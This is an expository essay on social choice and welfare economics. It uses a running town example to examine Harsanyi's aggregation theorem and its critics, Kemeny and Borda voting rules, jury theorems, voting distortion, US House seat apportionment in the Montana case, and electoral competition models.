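The proof assumes that Ana's outcomes can be combined freely with Ben's. Harsanyi's original proof made a similar assumption without stating it, and Coulhon and Mongin (1989) call that proof faulty. The theorem still holds, and *More on Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1985) proves it without the assumption.

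### Where the weights come from

Ana's weight, S(1, 0), is the social value of an outcome in which she gets her best result and Ben gets his worst. To know that number, the town must already have judged how much Ana's gains matter compared with Ben's. The theorem shows that consistent judgements of this kind take the form of weights, but it doesn't determine what the weights are.

In the town, the three premises don't rule out any project. The library wins if Ana's utility gets enough weight, the clinic if Ben's does, and the road if Cara's does. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) uses a table of utilities like the town's to show that, if people's preferences differ enough, a weighted sum can represent any expected-utility ranking of the options. The residents' preferences differ that much, because no two different lotteries over the projects leave all three indifferent.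 Pareto indifference therefore places no constraint on the town's ranking.

Harsanyi thought that a rational and impartial person must "act as if he made quantitative interpersonal comparisons of utility". He compared this to the way someone whose bets are consistent acts as if assigning a probability to every event, even without good evidence. The analogy is helpful, but two consistent planners can give people's utilities different weights, just as two consistent gamblers can assign different probabilities to the same event.

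Impartiality seems to require equal weights. If welfare is comparable between people, swapping Ana's level with Ben's seems to leave an outcome equally good, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that this principle leads to an unweighted sum on a common scale. But applying the principle requires knowing when Ana and Ben are equally well off, which the town did not know.

One way to avoid the problem is to rescale each person's scores before adding them, so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1. The clinic then wins with about 1.86, against 1.6 for the library and 1.33 for the road, and doubling Cara's scores makes no difference. This rule, called relative utilitarianism, is practical but can be unfair, because a person who faces a slight inconvenience counts as much as one whose life is at stake.

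Many economists reject all comparisons of welfare between people. Ng defends them in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, partly by using Francis Edgeworth's smallest noticeable increase in happiness as a common unit. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that such a unit has the awkward implication that a more sensitive person gains more welfare from the same rise in income. Still, refusing to compare does not help the town, because any choice between the clinic and the road favours Ben or Cara. Economists sometimes infer weights from a government's taxes or include them when appraising public projects.

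### Whether these utilities measure welfare

Amartya Sen accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but doubted that it supported utilitarianism. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities describe how people rank lotteries, whereas classical utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham wanted to add up happiness. Harsanyi had not shown that these utilities match happiness. John Weymark added in 1991 that other numbers can represent the same ranking of lotteries. With those numbers, the social formula would no longer be a plain sum, so the sum may only reflect a convenient choice of scale.

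The objection can change which project wins. Suppose the town's table measures welfare and the residents are cautious, so that each values a lottery by the average square root of the welfare it might bring. Ana would prefer 4 points for certain to an even chance of 0 or 10, since √4 = 2 and the average of √0 and √10 is about 1.6. Harsanyi's theorem applies to these square roots. With equal weights, they total about 6.4 for the library, 6.0 for the clinic and 6.6 for the road, so the road wins even though the clinic produces the most welfare.

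Adding square roots gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off, an approach philosophers call prioritarianism. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk reach a result that is interesting even if Sen is right. They conclude that, with impartiality added, Harsanyi's premises link the right attitude to inequality with the right attitude to risk. If people should be neutral about risks to their own welfare, society should maximise total welfare, and if people should be cautious, society should give priority to the worse off.

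Harsanyi replied that Sen's refusal to call these utilities a measure of welfare was a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, thinks that Harsanyi missed Sen's point but had good reason not to be persuaded by it. Greaves argues that "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory. Similarly, we can tell which of two boxes is bigger by seeing which fits through a door, but "twice as big" could refer to height or volume. Harsanyi suggested one way of making the scale precise and asked whether utilitarianism is true on that scale. If Greaves is right, Harsanyi made no mistake, but a planner who reports total welfare is relying partly on a choice of scale.

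Fleurbaey and Mongin try to answer Sen by starting with an observer who ranks outcomes that involve no risk by total welfare, measured independently of lotteries. They assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's premises. By Harsanyi's theorem, a weighted sum of lottery utilities must then give the same ranking as total welfare. If outcomes vary enough, this is possible only when each person's lottery utility is a rescaled version of their welfare. Anyone else who accepts Harsanyi's premises must therefore also use a weighted sum of welfare, though the weights may be unequal.

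The weak point is the assumption that the ranking can be extended. It can't be extended for the cautious residents, because Harsanyi's premises require adding square roots while the observer adds welfare. A utilitarian who thinks people may reasonably be cautious about their own welfare would have to reject one of the premises. Fleurbaey and Mongin know of no utilitarian who would reject the extension as irrelevant to utilitarianism, but they accept that the premises are open to challenge. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) concedes that he and Sen had ignored a feature of expected utility theory, but he does not think this feature settles the debate in Harsanyi's favour.

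### A fair chance

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond questioned the premise that society's ranking should satisfy independence. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, illustrate the objection with two patients who have an equal claim to a single kidney. Giving it to either patient is equally good. Independence implies that a coin toss between two equally good outcomes is as good as either of them, so tossing a coin is no better than giving the kidney to the first patient. Many people think the toss is better because it gives both patients a chance.

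A judge took the same view in the trial of Holmes, a seaman who had helped to throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge said that the victims should have been chosen by lot, both to put people with equal rights on an equal footing and to guard against partiality. Harsanyi could accept the point about partiality, since a lottery that prevents corruption may improve the results. He would find the point about equal footing harder to accept, because it implies that an equal chance is valuable in itself.

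One reply is that the outcomes have been described in too little detail. If "receiving the kidney after a fair draw" counts as a different outcome from "receiving the kidney through favouritism", society can prefer the draw without violating independence. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this reply but stress that it still needs an exact and consistent way to redescribe the outcomes.

Another reply is that a planner who values tosses would never stop tossing. Once the coin has favoured the first patient, the planner again faces a choice between handing over the kidney and tossing for it. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, answer that the situation has changed, because the second patient has now had a chance. They replace independence with weaker axioms that favour randomising between equally good options when people's interests conflict. For two people,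 one function that fits their axioms is

W = A(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂

where u₁ and u₂ are expected utilities and A is at least 0 but less than 1. If the kidney is worth 1 to either patient, giving it to one of them outright scores A, while a fair toss scores (1 + A)/2, which is higher. After the toss, the function gives less weight to the person who would have won had the coin landed the other way, so there is no reason to toss again.

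Harsanyi also objected that life already contains "the great biological lottery produced by nature", and asked why an official lottery should be any fairer. Epstein and Segal can agree that the natural lottery sometimes makes another one unnecessary. But their model does not specify when the record of past lotteries begins, so a government using it would have to decide which earlier luck to count.

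### The separateness of persons

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected that utilitarians take a principle that suits one person and apply it to a whole society. Ana may sensibly put up with a painful operation to improve her health, because she will enjoy the benefit. But if the town builds the clinic, Ben gains and Cara gets nothing in return. Adding up their scores treats gains and losses in different lives as if they belonged to one life.

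Harsanyi's theorem is a partial answer, because it derives the sum from individuals' own rankings rather than from the idea that society is one large person. Harsanyi wanted to exclude the interests of a "superindividual state". But his premises don't give Cara a reason to accept her loss. They also treat society's choice between outcomes for different people much like one person's choice between risks, which is the step Rawls rejected.

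Harsanyi and Rawls both asked what people would choose if they didn't know who they would be. Harsanyi gave them an equal chance of being anyone, so they would choose the option with the highest average utility, which in the town is the clinic. Rawls did not let them use probabilities and argued that they would choose by maximin. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk find his grounds for excluding probabilities unconvincing.

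Maximin would prefer a project that gave each resident 3 to the road, which gives them 2, 4 and 10, even though Cara would lose 7 points and the worst-off resident would gain only 1. Rawls meant maximin for a society's basic institutions, judged by goods such as income and opportunity, so this example counts more against using it to choose projects than against his theory of justice. His objection to adding up welfare across people also doesn't depend on maximin.

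People who care about equality can reject Pareto indifference instead. In Step 1 of the proof, one coin toss gives Ana and Ben either both good outcomes or both bad outcomes, while the second always gives a good outcome to one and a bad outcome to the other. Each person has the same odds in both tosses, but an egalitarian may prefer the first because it always gives them equal outcomes. Harsanyi thought that critics who found his formula not egalitarian enough should reject Pareto indifference and keep expected utility.

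### Weaker premises and conflicting forecasts

Later theorists have shown that social welfare can still be a sum, or close to one, without some of Harsanyi's assumptions. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that a rule that violates the Pareto principle only slightly is still close to a weighted sum. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020) derive a broadly utilitarian rule even if neither individuals nor society satisfy any axiom of expected utility. However, they start from a single ranking that already includes comparisons between people.

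*Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) derives expected total utility for a finite population without requiring completeness, continuity or interpersonal comparisons. However, the utilities need not be single numbers, and the social ranking can leave some pairs of options unranked, so the result may not provide an objective function.

A sum can also be derived without considering risk. Marcus Fleming proved in 1952 that, under some technical conditions, it is enough to assume that the choice between two outcomes never depends on people whom it doesn't affect. An egalitarian can reject this assumption too, because how much a gain to Ana matters may depend on how well off she is compared with everyone else.

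A more serious problem for politics is that Harsanyi's theorem assumes everyone agrees on the probabilities and, as Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain, does not extend to cases where people may disagree about them. Suppose the town is considering a bypass. Ana wants more trade in the centre and expects the bypass to bring it. Ben wants a quieter centre and expects the bypass to reduce trade. Both support the bypass, but only because they disagree about what it will do, and at least one of them will be disappointed.

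A planner could reasonably give weight to what Ana and Ben want without deferring to both their forecasts. The Pareto condition would then apply only when people agree on the probabilities as well as on the choice. People who disagree about a policy often disagree about its effects.

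## Voting rules and seat allocation as answers to chosen objectives

Ballots contain much less information than a table of welfare levels, yet many rules for counting them are exact solutions to an optimisation problem. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this out, because a rule can minimise something and still break one of his conditions. The dispute is then about what the rule should minimise.

### Five ballots and two winners

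Suppose three voters rank A first, B second and C third, while two voters rank B first, C second and A third. Kemeny's rule, named after the mathematician John Kemeny, chooses the ranking that has the fewest disagreements with the ballots. Each voter who orders a pair of options the other way round counts as one disagreement. There are six rankings to compare:

| Ranking | Disagreements with each of the three A-B-C voters | Disagreements with each of the two B-C-A voters | Total |
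|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 1 | 11 |

Suppose three voters rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Kemeny's rule elects A, because the ranking A, B, C has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the ballots, a total of 4. Borda's points method elects B from the same ballots, because B has the lowest average rank. B's average is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1)/5 = 1.6, and A's is (3 × 1 + 2 × 3)/5 = 1.8.

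The difference comes from C, an option that every voter ranks below B. If C withdrew, A would win under both rules by three votes to two. With C present, the voters who prefer A to B put them one place apart, while those who prefer B to A put them two places apart, and Borda's method gives the wider gap more weight. Condorcet thought this was a mistake, and *Optimal Group Decisions* (Young 1994) quotes his complaint that a method relying on "irrelevant factors" is bound to lead to error. But the wider gap could also be a sign that B's supporters care more, and a ranked ballot gives them no other way to show it. Kemeny's rule ignores C when it compares A with B, except when there is a majority cycle.

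A third objective is to spread the disagreements evenly among voters. The ranking B, A, C has one more disagreement in total than Kemeny's choice, but every voter has exactly one, whereas A, B, C matches three voters' rankings completely and contradicts each of the other two on two of the three pairs. In *Egalitarianism in the rank aggregation problem*, Contucci, Panizzi and colleagues (2014) propose considering both the average disagreement and how much disagreement varies between voters. They tried this on 24,921 people's ratings of five jokes. Compared with the ranking that three common voting methods produced, one alternative raised the average disagreement by about 1% and cut the variation by more than 10%. They leave the poll's organiser to decide whether that is a good trade.

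Young writes Kemeny's rule in the standard form of an optimisation problem. Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if the social ranking puts option i above option j and 0 if it doesn't, and let wᵢⱼ be the number of voters who prefer i to j. The problem is then:

maximise Σ wᵢⱼxᵢⱼ, subject to xᵢⱼ + xⱼᵢ = 1 and xᵢⱼ + xⱼₖ + xₖᵢ ≤ 2

The equation makes the ranking complete and the inequality keeps it free of cycles. A solution always exists, even if the voters' majorities form a cycle, but there may be several. In the town, the rankings L-C-R, C-R-L and R-L-C tie with four disagreements each, so the rule does not settle which option wins. The problem can also be hard to solve. Twenty options have more than 10¹⁸ possible rankings, and *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* notes that finding even the winner under Kemeny's rule is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large election.

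### Votes as evidence about a right answer

All this treats a vote as a statement of what the voter wants. Condorcet treated it as a judgement, possibly mistaken, about which option is best for society. Suppose an odd number of people vote on two options, one of which is correct, and each person independently has the same chance p of voting correctly, with p above ½. Condorcet's jury theorem states that the majority's chance of being correct rises with the number of voters and approaches 1. If p is 0.6, the majority is right about 68% of the time with five voters and about 98% of the time with 101.

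The margin of a vote also affects how confident we should be that the majority is right. In Young's example, 100 voters, each independently right with probability 0.6, split 55 to 45. That split is about 58 times more likely if the majority is right than if the minority is, because each of the majority's ten extra votes multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.4.

A court may, however, prefer a less accurate rule that convicts fewer innocent people. With twelve jurors who are each right 60% of the time, a simple majority reaches the correct verdict about two times in three. Requiring unanimity to convict lowers this to just over one in two, but makes convicting an innocent person extremely unlikely. Unanimity is therefore sensible if a false conviction is much worse than a false acquittal.

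Unequal votes can produce more accurate decisions than equal ones. Young considers a central bank committee with two members who have been right 90% of the time and three who have been right 60% of the time. The most accurate rule weights each vote by log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the member's probability of being right, which gives the first two members about 5.4 times as much weight as the others. Where competence is known to differ, accuracy alone therefore favours unequal votes, and majority rule with equal votes needs some other justification.

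With three or more options, Condorcet's approach leads back to Kemeny's rule. Young imagines 60 voters judging which of three policies cuts crime most per dollar: more police (P), longer sentences (S) or training for ex-convicts (T). P beats S by 33 to 27, S beats T by 42 to 18, and T beats P by 35 to 25, so there is a cycle. Suppose each voter has the same chance p > ½ of judging any pair correctly, independently of other voters and other pairs. If the true ranking agrees with s of the 180 pairwise judgements, the probability of these votes is proportional to

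pˢ(1 − p)¹⁸⁰⁻ˢ

This increases with s, so the most likely true ranking is the one that agrees with the most judgements, which is Kemeny's choice. Here it is S, T, P, which agrees with 42 + 35 + 27 = 104 judgements and overrules only the narrowest of the three majorities. The next best is P, S, T, with 100. If p is 0.6, the first ranking is 1.5⁴ (about five) times as likely to be true as the second.

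The most likely ranking doesn't always begin with the option that is most likely to be best. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, points out that Borda's rule sometimes gives the better estimate of the single best option. The five ballots are an example if voters judge each pair correctly only 55% of the time and all six rankings were equally likely beforehand. A, B, C is still the most likely ranking, but both rankings with B on top fit the ballots fairly well, so B has about a 44% chance of being the best option and A about 40%. If the voters are right 65% of the time, A is ahead. So even a group that only wants the truth has to decide whether to look for the most likely ranking or the option most likely to be best.

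### Shared errors and questions without an answer

Voters' errors are rarely independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot stops people from copying each other's votes but doesn't stop them from having read the same misleading report. Suppose the public evidence on an issue is sound 80% of the time and misleading the rest. Each voter has a 70% chance of being right when the evidence is sound and a 40% chance when it is misleading, which averages to 64%. The majority in a huge electorate is right only about 80% of the time, because it is almost certainly wrong whenever the evidence is misleading.

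If the theorem is applied separately to each state of the evidence, voters' errors may be independent. But voters do worse than chance when the evidence is misleading, which violates the theorem's other assumption. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) use more defensible assumptions to prove a more modest result, that large crowds are fallible but still do better than small groups.

Adding voters can make a majority decision worse. Magdon-Ismail and Xia (2018), in *A Mathematical Model For Optimal Decisions In A Representative Democracy*, consider voters whose chances of being right are spread evenly between 0 and 0.99. The average is just below one half, so the majority in a large electorate is almost certain to be wrong. If the voters instead form groups of five and each group sends its most competent member to vote, the representatives' average is about 0.83 and their majority is almost certain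 to be right. Magdon-Ismail and Xia then optimise the group size. If the cost of holding a vote does not depend on the number of representatives, the best group size stays below a fixed limit as the population grows, so a larger country should have proportionally more representatives. The example assumes that each group can identify its most competent member, which is plausible for a household but less so for a constituency.

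All these results also hold only if a correct answer exists independently of the vote. That assumption is reasonable when people share an aim but disagree about the means, as members of a central bank's board might. It is much less reasonable in the town, where Ana, Ben and Cara may agree on every fact about the three projects and still want different ones.

Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan object to the whole approach in *The Myth of Benevolence*. They accept that a jury looks for a fact, because whether the defendant committed the crime doesn't depend on the jurors' values. But in their view, treating politics as this kind of "truth judgment" assumes that a public good exists independently of everyone's preferences and can be discovered. On that assumption, they argue, people who disagree are simply mistaken, so there is no need to compromise with them. Limits on government then look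 as foolish as forbidding scientists to investigate something, and democracy differs from hereditary monarchy only in how often it finds the answer.

Their alternative builds on Buchanan's earlier view that only individuals have goals, so the idea of "national goals" is contradictory. Politics is then a complicated exchange between people with their own values, including views of what is good for others. An outcome is acceptable if it comes from a process that lets people express those values fairly.

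This argument is persuasive about the town but not about Young's crime policies, where one policy does prevent more crime per dollar than another. People can also believe in an objective public good without being committed to overriding liberty, because liberty may be part of that good. According to a footnote, the argument was mainly Buchanan's, and Brennan had misgivings on roughly this point. Most political decisions mix questions of fact with conflicts of interest, and a ballot doesn't separate them. Young observes that Kemeny's rule can serve both as a compromise between preferences and as an estimate of the truth, so a council could adopt it without settling the dispute, although the council could not then tell the losing side that the vote had proved them wrong.

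### How much welfare a ranking leaves out

Distortion is the usual measure of how badly a voting rule can do at maximising total welfare when it has only ranked ballots. It is the largest possible ratio of the highest total welfare available to the total welfare of the rule's choice, taken over all possible ballots and all welfare levels consistent with them. A distortion of 1 would mean that the rule always finds the best option.

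In *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026) assume, as is common, that each voter has one point of welfare to divide among the options. This makes voters' welfare comparable by stipulation, much as relative utilitarianism does. They prove that the worst case always occurs when each voter splits the point equally among their top few options and gives the rest nothing.

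If A wins on the five ballots, the worst case is that A's three supporters are indifferent between all the options, while the other two voters care only about B. A's total is then 3 × 1/3 = 1 and B's is 1 + 2 = 3, a ratio of 3. If B wins, the worst case is that A's supporters care only about A and the other two are indifferent. B's total is then 2/3 and A's is 3 + 2/3, a ratio of 5.5. If the group must pick one option outright and wants to limit the worst possible loss, it should pick A.

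The guarantee weakens as the number of options grows. Even if a rule may choose by lottery, the best achievable distortion grows in proportion to the square root of the number of options. Ebadian and colleagues warn that these general bounds can be a poor guide to elections with few options. When they calculated exact figures for such elections, the losses were much smaller than the bounds suggested, and the ranking of the rules changed.

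Much better guarantees are possible if preferences have a spatial pattern. In the metric version of the problem, voters and candidates are points in a space, and each voter prefers closer candidates. The aim is to minimise the average distance from the voters to the winner. *Of the People* (Cheng, Dughmi and Kempe, 2017) gives an example on a line. Just under half the voters are at −1, and just over half are slightly to the right of 0. One candidate is at −1 and the other at 1. The candidate at 1 wins narrowly, with an average distance of about 1.5 compared with about 0.5 for the loser, so the distortion is 3.

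No voting rule that picks a winner without chance can guarantee a distortion below 3, and some rules achieve 3. In Plurality Veto, one such rule, each candidate starts with one point for each first-choice vote, and voters take turns removing a point from their least favourite candidate who still has any. Lotteries can do better. In the example, tossing a coin between the candidates gives an expected distance of 1, which is twice the best possible. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) nearly closed the remaining gap for lotteries in general. A lottery over many candidates is hard to explain to voters, but *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) proved that two candidates are enough to beat 3, though only by a tiny amount so far.

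| Kind of rule | Best guarantee proved | No rule can guarantee less than |
|---|---|---|
| No use of chance | 3 | 3 |
| Lottery over any number of candidates | 2.1248 | 2.11264 |
| Lottery over two candidates | Very slightly below 3 | 7/3 |

Who stands for election can matter more than the voting rule. Cheng and colleagues show that if two candidates are drawn at random from the voters, and the voters' positions lie on a line, the expected distortion of majority voting is at most about 1.17.

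These results are impressive given how little information a ranking contains, but they depend on the objective. In the example with a distortion of 3, most voters preferred the winner. Counting that outcome as a loss assumes that a minority's strong preferences can outweigh a majority's weak ones. Someone who believes in adding up welfare will accept this assumption, but someone who thinks each voter's preference should count the same, however strong it is, will see nothing wrong with the result.

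### Dividing seats between states

No feasible allocation of the 435 seats in the US House of Representatives gives exactly equal representation, even though the population figures are known and everyone wants equality. Each state must get a whole number of seats and at least one, and no district may cross a state border.

The argument over how to treat fractions of a seat began with the first US census. The Supreme Court recounts the history in *US Department of Commerce v. Montana* (1992), published on FindLaw. At one representative per 30,000 people, Connecticut was due 7.89 seats and Rhode Island 2.28. Thomas Jefferson's method drops the fractions, giving 7 and 2. John Quincy Adams later proposed rounding every fraction up, which would give 8 and 3. Daniel Webster's method rounds to the nearest whole number, giving 8 and 2. Alexander Hamilton wanted to give the spare seats to the states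 with the largest fractions, but under his method a state can lose a seat when the House gets bigger.

In the 1920s Congress could not agree on a method, and a committee of mathematicians from the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the options. Its test was to take any two states and ask whether moving one seat between them would make their districts more equal. It found five workable methods, each of which passes the test for a different measure of inequality. Three of them were central to the later dispute:

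| Method | What it minimises between any two states |
|---|---|
| Dean (harmonic mean) | Absolute difference in people per representative |
| Webster (major fractions) | Absolute difference in representatives per person |
| Hill (equal proportions) | Relative difference in either |

The committee recommended Hill's method, partly because it works for both ways of expressing the ratio and partly because it ranked in the middle of the five methods for favouring small states. Congress made it law in 1941.

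After the 1990 census this method cost Montana one of its two seats, and the state sued. Dean's method would have left Montana with two seats and given Washington eight instead of nine, with no change anywhere else. The populations in the judgment show what was at stake. (It prints 401,838 for the size of two Montana districts, a slip for 401,828, which is half of 803,655.)

| | Montana 1, Washington 9 | Montana 2, Washington 8 |
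|---|---|---|
| People per district in Montana | 803,655 | 401,828 |
| People per district in Washington | 543,105 | 610,993 |
| Absolute gap | 260,550 | 209,165 |
| Relative gap (larger district compared with smaller) | 48.0% | 52.1% |
| Gap in representatives per million people | 0.60 | 0.85 |

Moving the seat from Washington to Montana lowers the absolute gap in district population by about 51,000 people but raises the relative gap by four percentage points. It also widens the gap in representatives per person, so Webster's method would have kept the seat in Washington too.

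The formulas behind the methods confirm these results. Each method hands out seats one at a time to the state with the highest priority number, which is its population divided by a figure that depends on how many seats it already has. For a state's nth seat, Hill's method divides by the geometric mean of n − 1 and n, and Dean's by their harmonic mean. Under Hill's method, Montana's claim to a second seat scores about 568,000, below the 576,000 for Washington's claim to a ninth. Under Dean's, Montana's claim scores about 603,000, above Washington's 577,000.

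A lower court sided with Montana, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It held that "neither mathematical analysis nor constitutional interpretation provides a conclusive answer" to whether inequality should be measured in absolute or relative terms. The Constitution requires representation according to population, but the Court found that this principle does not single out one measure of inequality. The Court upheld Congress's choice because it was made in good faith and within Congress's powers.

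The Court also approved of using a fixed formula. Montana had objected that the automatic calculation let Congress avoid making a new decision after each census. The Court replied that a rule that is applied consistently but can still be changed serves the public well by keeping partisan fights out of the process. This supports a limited form of the procedural claim, in which the formula works like a treaty.

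Choosing the formula was a partisan fight. In 1941 Hill's method gave Arkansas, a Democratic state, a seat that would otherwise have gone to Michigan, which leaned Republican. Congress voted along party lines, except that Michigan's Democrats opposed the bill. The members who adopted the formula knew which party would gain first, but it has kept later Congresses from arguing over each seat.

### Sampling district maps

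Once a state has its seats, someone must draw the districts. There is no need to choose between reducing absolute and relative population gaps at this stage, because within one state the two rise and fall together, as the court noted in the Montana judgment. Courts can therefore insist on nearly equal populations. An enormous number of maps would still be lawful, and they can produce very different results from the same votes.

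Since the 1960s, people have proposed using computers to find the best electoral map. One obstacle is the number of possible maps. There are more than 700 trillion ways to divide a nine-by-nine grid of squares into nine connected districts of nine squares each, and a real state has thousands of precincts. A more basic obstacle is the lack of an agreed objective. State laws often call for compact districts that respect county lines and keep communities together, and federal law protects minority voters, but these laws rarely specify how much of one aim to give up for another. Anyone who combined these aims into a single score would have to choose the weights. Two maps with almost the same score could also favour different parties, so a party that controlled the formula could get much of what it wanted by adjusting the weights.

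Researchers often generate a large sample of lawful maps and compare the proposed map with them. A typical program starts from one lawful map, merges two neighbouring districts, divides the merged area again at random and keeps the result if it meets the legal requirements. It repeats this many thousands of times. The researchers then use votes from past elections to work out how many seats each party would have won under each map. If a legislature's map gives its majority party ten seats out of thirteen, and almost none of the sampled maps give it more than eight, somebody probably drew the map to get that result, because where the party's voters live is unlikely to explain it.

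Sampling suits the question courts usually face, whether a particular map is abusive. A judge can answer that without knowing which map is best, and the comparison allows for geography, such as one party's voters being concentrated in cities. Researchers must still make value judgements about what counts as a lawful map and how often the program should produce maps of each kind. A typical map may also be unfair. If a party has 40% of the vote in every neighbourhood, it loses every district on every possible map, so its winning no seats will not look unusual in any sample.

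## Whether elections and legislatures maximise anything

Some economists think that competition for votes leads parties to the policies a welfare-maximising government would have chosen. They see elections as similar to markets, where shoppers want bargains and firms want profits, yet under the right conditions their trades leave no way to make one person better off without making another worse off. If so, elections would be an example of as-if maximisation, which is behaviour that matches the solution of an optimisation problem although nobody is solving it.

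### Two parties and five voters

Anthony Downs wanted a rule for governments as simple as the rule that firms maximise profit. In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) he assumed that every government "seeks to maximize political support" and that the parties out of power want to win the next election. He fixed the parties' aim in advance so that the theory would not be trivially true.

Suppose five voters want their town to spend 1, 2, 3, 7 and 10 million on parks, and each votes for whichever of two parties promises the nearer budget. By Black's result, the median voter's favourite, 3 million, beats any other budget. For example, it beats 5 million by three votes to two, because the people who want 1, 2 and 3 million all vote for it. Two parties that care only about winning will therefore both promise 3 million.

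Duggan (2004), in *Candidate Objectives and Electoral Equilibrium*, shows why no other pair of promises is stable. If one party promises anything else, its rival can win for certain by promising 3 million. The pair can therefore be stable only if the rival is already certain to win. But then the losing party could copy the rival's promise and win half the time, so the pair is not stable.

The median budget of 3 million also minimises the total distance to the voters' preferred budgets, which is 14 million. Raising or cutting the budget slightly brings it closer to two voters' preferences and further from the other three. If every voter loses the same amount of welfare for each million of distance, the two parties have unintentionally maximised total welfare.

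If each voter's loss grows with the square of the distance between the budget and their favourite, the best budget is the average of the favourites, 4.6 million, rather than the 3 million both parties promise. If the voter who wants 10 million came to want 100 million, the average would rise to 22.6 million, but both parties would still promise 3 million.

The result also doesn't show what the parties care about. Suppose one party wants the lowest possible parks budget, the other wants the highest, and neither cares about holding office for its own sake. Each still has to beat the other to get any of what it wants, so both move towards the median until they meet there.

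### Voters who might vote either way

Real parties can't predict votes this well, because people also care about a candidate's honesty, record or accent. Coughlin and Nitzan (1981), in *Electoral outcomes with probabilistic voting and Nash social welfare maxima*, assumed that parties know only how likely each person is to vote for them. If one party promises policy x and the other promises y, voter i supports the first with probability

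uᵢ(x) / (uᵢ(x) + uᵢ(y))

where uᵢ is the voter's utility, which must be positive. If x is worth 6 to Ana and y is worth 3, she votes for the first party two times in three.

Now suppose both parties promise the same policy, worth u to Ana, and one of them considers a small change that would raise this to u + d. Her probability of supporting that party rises from ½ by about d/4u. The party's gain therefore depends on the percentage change in her utility. Adding up over all voters, the change wins votes if the percentage gains outweigh the percentage losses, which is the same as saying that it raises the sum of the logarithms of people's utilities. Neither party can gain by moving only when both promise the policy that solves

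maximise ln u₁(x) + … + ln uₙ(x)

The same policy maximises the product of the utilities, which economists call Nash welfare after John Nash's theory of bargaining.

The three residents dividing 100 coins produced an endless majority cycle when each voted for the larger share. If utility is the number of coins, the product of their utilities is largest when each gets a third, and both parties will promise that. Against this equal split, a party that offered 50 to Ana, 50 to Ben and nothing to Cara would win for certain if Ana and Ben always voted for the larger share. Under Coughlin and Nitzan's assumption, Ana and Ben each support it with probability 0.6 and Cara never does. It can expect 1.2 of the three votes, and it has a 36% chance of winning both Ana and Ben, whom it needs for a majority.

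This result depends on many assumptions. There are two parties, everyone votes, and the winner keeps its promise. Each party maximises its expected number of votes. Policies vary continuously, and each extra unit of a good is worth no more to a person than the one before. Utility must also have a meaningful zero, because adding 100 to Ana's utilities would bring the ratio between them close to 1 and make her almost equally likely to vote for either party.

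Changing how voters respond changes what the parties maximise. If a voter's probability of choosing a party depends on the difference between two utilities instead of their ratio, and all voters are equally responsive, the parties converge on the policy with the highest sum of utilities. Duggan points out that the two models are equivalent, because taking logarithms turns a ratio of utilities into a difference. Whether an election maximises the sum or the product therefore depends on which numbers one calls "utility", much as in the dispute between Harsanyi and Sen. Duggan avoids the name "utilitarian optimum" because the model's utilities are inferred from how people vote and have no special moral standing.

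Enough voters must also be unpredictable. If party positions almost determine how people vote, the parties may have no stable pair of promises, even with a single issue. Banks and Duggan (2005), in *Probabilistic Voting in the Spatial Model of Elections*, show that when a median exists and voters are nearly predictable, the parties will vary their promises but keep them close to the median.

*A Theory of Voting in Large Elections* (McKelvey and Patty, 1999) shows that, under very weak assumptions about preferences, parties facing a large enough electorate choose the policy that maximises the expected sum of voters' utilities. In a large electorate one vote almost never decides the result, so each person votes mainly on personal feelings about the candidates. Policy has only a tiny effect on any one vote, but across millions of voters this is enough to draw the parties to the policy that maximises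 the sum. McKelvey and Patty add that each person's weight in the sum depends on how the model scales their utility.

Strong feelings can also influence an election through turnout. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* studies elections in which voting is voluntary and takes time. People with more at stake are more likely to vote, and under suitable conditions the majority in a large election chooses the option with the higher total welfare. Compulsory voting would remove this advantage.

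### The votes that are easiest to win

People differ in how readily they switch parties. Winer (2023), in *Political Competition and the Study of Public Policy*, shows that competing parties then act as if they were maximising

S = θ₁v₁ + … + θₙvₙ

where vⱼ is voter j's welfare and θⱼ measures how much a small gain in that welfare raises the chance of winning j's vote. Suppose the parties must divide 100 million between two equally large regions, North and South, and welfare in each is the logarithm of its share. If voters in both regions are equally responsive, each region gets 50 million. If northerners are three times as responsive, both parties will promise North 75 and South 25. South loses because its voters are loyal, not because they need less.

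The division is still efficient in the narrow sense that nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. If a party's proposal left room to help some voters without hurting others, the party could always win votes by changing it. Coughlin (1982), in *Pareto optimality of policy proposals with probabilistic voting*, proved this more generally. But efficiency in this sense rules out very little, since giving everything to North would also be efficient.

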